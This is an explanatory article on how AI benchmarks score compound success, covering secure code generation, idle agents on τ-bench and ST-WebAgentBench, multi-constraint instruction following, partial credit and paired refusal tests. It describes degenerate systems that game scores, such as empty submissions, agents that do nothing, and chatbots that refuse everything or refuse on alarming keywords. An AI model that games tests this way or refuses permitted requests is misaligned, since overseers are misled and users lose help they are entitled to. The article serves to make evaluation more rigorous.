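These averages would also be easy to beat if an empty program counted as secure. A system could write working but vulnerable code for half the tasks and nothing for the rest. It would score 50% on function and 50% on security, and its geometric mean of 50% would be higher than any model's in the table.

To prevent this, Wu and colleagues ran an agent that made no changes on 762 candidate tasks. It failed both sets of tests on 754. In most of the other eight, the service could not start without the missing code, so no attack could succeed and the empty submission passed the security tests. Wu and colleagues removed those tasks. On the final benchmark, the mixed system would therefore score zero on security.

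Wu and colleagues used another trivial program as a control, the vulnerable code with the correct fix pasted in as comments. It behaves exactly like the original, so it should fail the security tests. Some older tests only searched the source code for certain words, and one passed a vulnerable program once a single comment was added. The team replaced such tests with ones that attack the running program.

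As a result, the security and joint rates in the table are close. Nearly every submission that passed the security tests also worked, so the security rate could roughly stand in for the joint rate, but the functional rate could not. When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's joint rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional rate fell by 1.5 points.

### Agents that earn credit without acting

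Web agents often have to follow rules, such as asking permission before deleting a record, as well as finish the task. An agent that never clicks anything would comply perfectly. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) therefore reports completion under policy, which gives credit only if the agent completes the task and breaks none of the rules that apply.

The benchmark has 375 tasks and 3,057 rules, about eight per task. The three agents tested all used GPT-4o, an older model. Their completion under policy was 18.2% on tasks with few rules and 7.1% on tasks with more than five.

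An idle agent can still earn credit when doing nothing is correct. In *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The benchmark compares the final state of the company's database with the correct state, and on some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for required text.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and decline, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that ends the conversation immediately also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6.0% on the shop tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an agent can pass slightly fewer shop tasks by doing nothing, 5 out of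 115 (4.3%).

As with the constant reply in the dialogue contest, a joint score would help only if it included a criterion the idle agent fails, such as looking up the booking and giving the customer the right answer.

Measuring reliability makes the idle agent look even better. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. The idle agent does the same thing every time, so its airline score is 38% for any k. A real agent that succeeds on 85% of its attempts at every task would have a pass^8 of only 27% (0.85⁸) if the attempts were independent.

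### Instructions with several parts

A request to a chatbot may specify a length, a keyword and a layout at once. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Its two main scores are instruction-level accuracy, the share of individual instructions that the model follows, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts for which it follows every instruction.

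Most IFEval prompts contain only one or two such instructions, and the best models now get close to full marks. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by spreading the instructions over a conversation and requiring the final answer to satisfy them all. In one part of the benchmark, a program checks up to three instructions about format. In the other, language models judge an average of 6.8 requirements per task, such as tone or audience.

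On the format tasks, the 14 models followed 37.5% of individual instructions on average and completed 25.1% of tasks in full. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 48.4%. On the other part, the models met 90.6% of individual requirements but gave a fully satisfactory answer only 53.0% to 76.5% of the time, depending on the model.

The difference grows with the number of instructions. On the format tasks, the share of instructions followed stayed between 33% and 40%, whether a task had one, two or three. The share of tasks completed in full fell from 33.4% to 20.5% and then to 12.5%, because each added instruction gave the model another chance to fail the task.

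*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) extends the test to twelve constraints per prompt, all checked by fixed rules. With eight constraints per prompt, the 15 models met 40.7% of individual constraints but met all eight on only 5.7% of prompts.

Models can also rank differently on the two scores. In Vasileva's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro came third on prompts satisfied in full (39.4%) but eleventh on individual constraints met (42.1%). Part of the reason may be that pooling all the constraints gives long lists more weight, just as pooled BLEU gives long sentences more weight. Pooling therefore lowers the score of a model that does well on short lists and badly on long ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose performance fell especially fast as the lists grew, scored 22.4% on both measures.

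A researcher can avoid this weighting by calculating the share of constraints met in each prompt and then averaging those shares. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which describes a training method for following several instructions at once, does this for its "soft" success rate. Its "hard" success rate is the share of prompts for which every constraint is met.

For short lists, the choice of score may matter little. *IndicIFEval* (2026), which adapts IFEval to 14 Indian languages, found higher scores for individual instructions than for whole prompts, but both scores showed the same overall trends.

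### The case for partial credit

If a task has many requirements, an all-or-nothing score can be close to zero for every system. Vasileva found that the share of prompts satisfied in full fell below 2% when prompts had eleven constraints. When scores are that low, it is hard to tell a poor system from a better one.

Suppose one system satisfies all ten constraints on 1% of prompts and another does so on 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need to test each system on about 2,300 prompts. If the constraints fail independently, the systems meet about 63% and 68% of individual constraints, and comparing those rates instead would take only about 170 prompts per system. Partial credit can also help in training, since a system that almost never gets a perfect result learns little if only perfect results are rewarded.

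Partly successful work may also be useful in itself. Dai and colleagues consider secure-pass@k too restrictive, because a developer can often repair a program that lacks only a few simple lines. They propose a score called SAFE, which gives partial credit for function but none for insecure code. For one program, it is

SAFE = secure × (e^t − 1) / (e − 1)

Here "secure" is 1 if the scanners find no vulnerability and 0 otherwise, and t is the share of unit tests that the program passes. A secure program gets 0.38 for passing half of the tests and 0.85 for passing 90%. An insecure program gets 0 even if it passes every test, and so does an empty program, which passes none.

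Partial credit is riskier when a system can meet some of the requirements by doing nothing. A blank answer contains no digits or forbidden words, so it earns credit for every prohibition unless the checker also requires some text. An all-or-nothing score gives it zero if the prompt asks for anything to be included.

Another way to avoid scores near zero is to vary the number of constraints. Vasileva reports the smallest number at which a model satisfies all of them less than half the time. That number is seven for GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, and three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. This measure still requires every constraint to hold on the same answer, and it separates the strongest models, although many of the weaker ones tie.

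### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

A chatbot should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, but no single request tests both. Each answer therefore has only one score, with no second score to multiply it by. Researchers usually report two rates instead, the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered.

A chatbot that always refuses scores 100% and 0%, so its geometric mean is zero. One that refuses at random half the time scores 50% on both metrics, so its geometric mean is 50%, even though it ignores what the user asked.

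One remedy is to pair each harmful request with a harmless one, worded as similarly as possible, and give credit only if the chatbot handles both correctly.

| Chatbot | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Geometric mean | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

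If a chatbot refuses at random with probability r, it handles a pair correctly with probability r(1 − r), which is at most 25%. Larger groups lower this maximum. With two harmful and two harmless requests in each group, it is 6.25%.

A researcher who only wants to remove the credit for random refusal doesn't need pairs. They can add the two rates and subtract 1, which statisticians call Youden's index. A chatbot that refuses at random has rates of r and 1 − r, so it gets zero for every value of r. A chatbot that handles 80% of each kind of request correctly gets 0.6. This is also the lowest possible value of its pair score (the lower Fréchet limit), which could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

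A chatbot that relies on alarming words can get a perfect score on Youden's index. Suppose every harmful request in a test contains the word "kill" and none of the harmless ones does. A program that refuses any request containing the word would refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one, so its index would be 1. If each harmful request were paired with a harmless one about killing weeds or killing a computer process, and the program had to handle both correctly to score, it would refuse both and score zero on every pair.

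However, pair scores are harder to interpret than the separate rates. People send one request at a time, so a pair score of 64% does not mean that 64% of users get the right response. It also doesn't show whether a chatbot refuses too much or too little, which the separate rates do. Labeling mistakes also affect pair scores more, because each pair depends on two labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, independently of one another, a perfect chatbot would score about 81% on pairs.

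### Pairs and groups in benchmarks for agents and code

The same design would stop an idle agent from earning credit on τ-bench. A benchmark designer could pair the customer who has a non-refundable ticket with one who has a refundable ticket. The idle agent would pass the first task and fail the second, so it would get no credit for the pair. An agent that refunds everyone would fail the first task and also get no credit.

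Secure-coding benchmarks already use pairs of solutions to check their tests. For each task in CWEval, Peng and colleagues wrote a secure solution and at least one vulnerable one that also works. The functional tests must accept both, and the security tests must accept only the secure one. Zhao and colleagues took their pairs from real projects, using the code just before and just after a developer fixed a vulnerability. They also required a third version, with the feature removed, to fail.

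Wu and colleagues also group their agent tasks. Each of their 150 vulnerabilities appears in three tasks, in which the agent has to write a missing function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. A model gets credit for the group only if its code works and is secure in all three.

| Model | Tasks passed | Vulnerabilities avoided in at least one task | Vulnerabilities avoided in all three tasks |
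|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 25.1% | 57 of 150 | 18 of 150 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 63 of 150 | 12 of 150 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 47 of 150 | 10 of 150 |
| Kimi-K3 | 16.4% | 47 of 150 | 3 of 150 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 each avoided 47 vulnerabilities at least once, but DeepSeek avoided ten of them in all three versions and Kimi only three. If Claude Fable 5's successes had been scattered at random over the tasks, it would have avoided only about two vulnerabilities in all three versions. It actually avoided 18, which suggests that it handles some vulnerabilities reliably and others hardly ever.

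These groups test whether a system is consistent. All three tasks call for the same secure behaviour, so a habit that is right for one, such as always checking array bounds, can be right for all three. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests have opposite correct answers, so they test whether a system can tell the two kinds of request apart.

Grouping also leaves fewer results to compare. The 450 tasks yield only 150 group scores, and Kimi's score of 2.0% comes from three vulnerabilities. For the weakest models, the group score therefore has the same problem as an all-or-nothing score on a long list of instructions.
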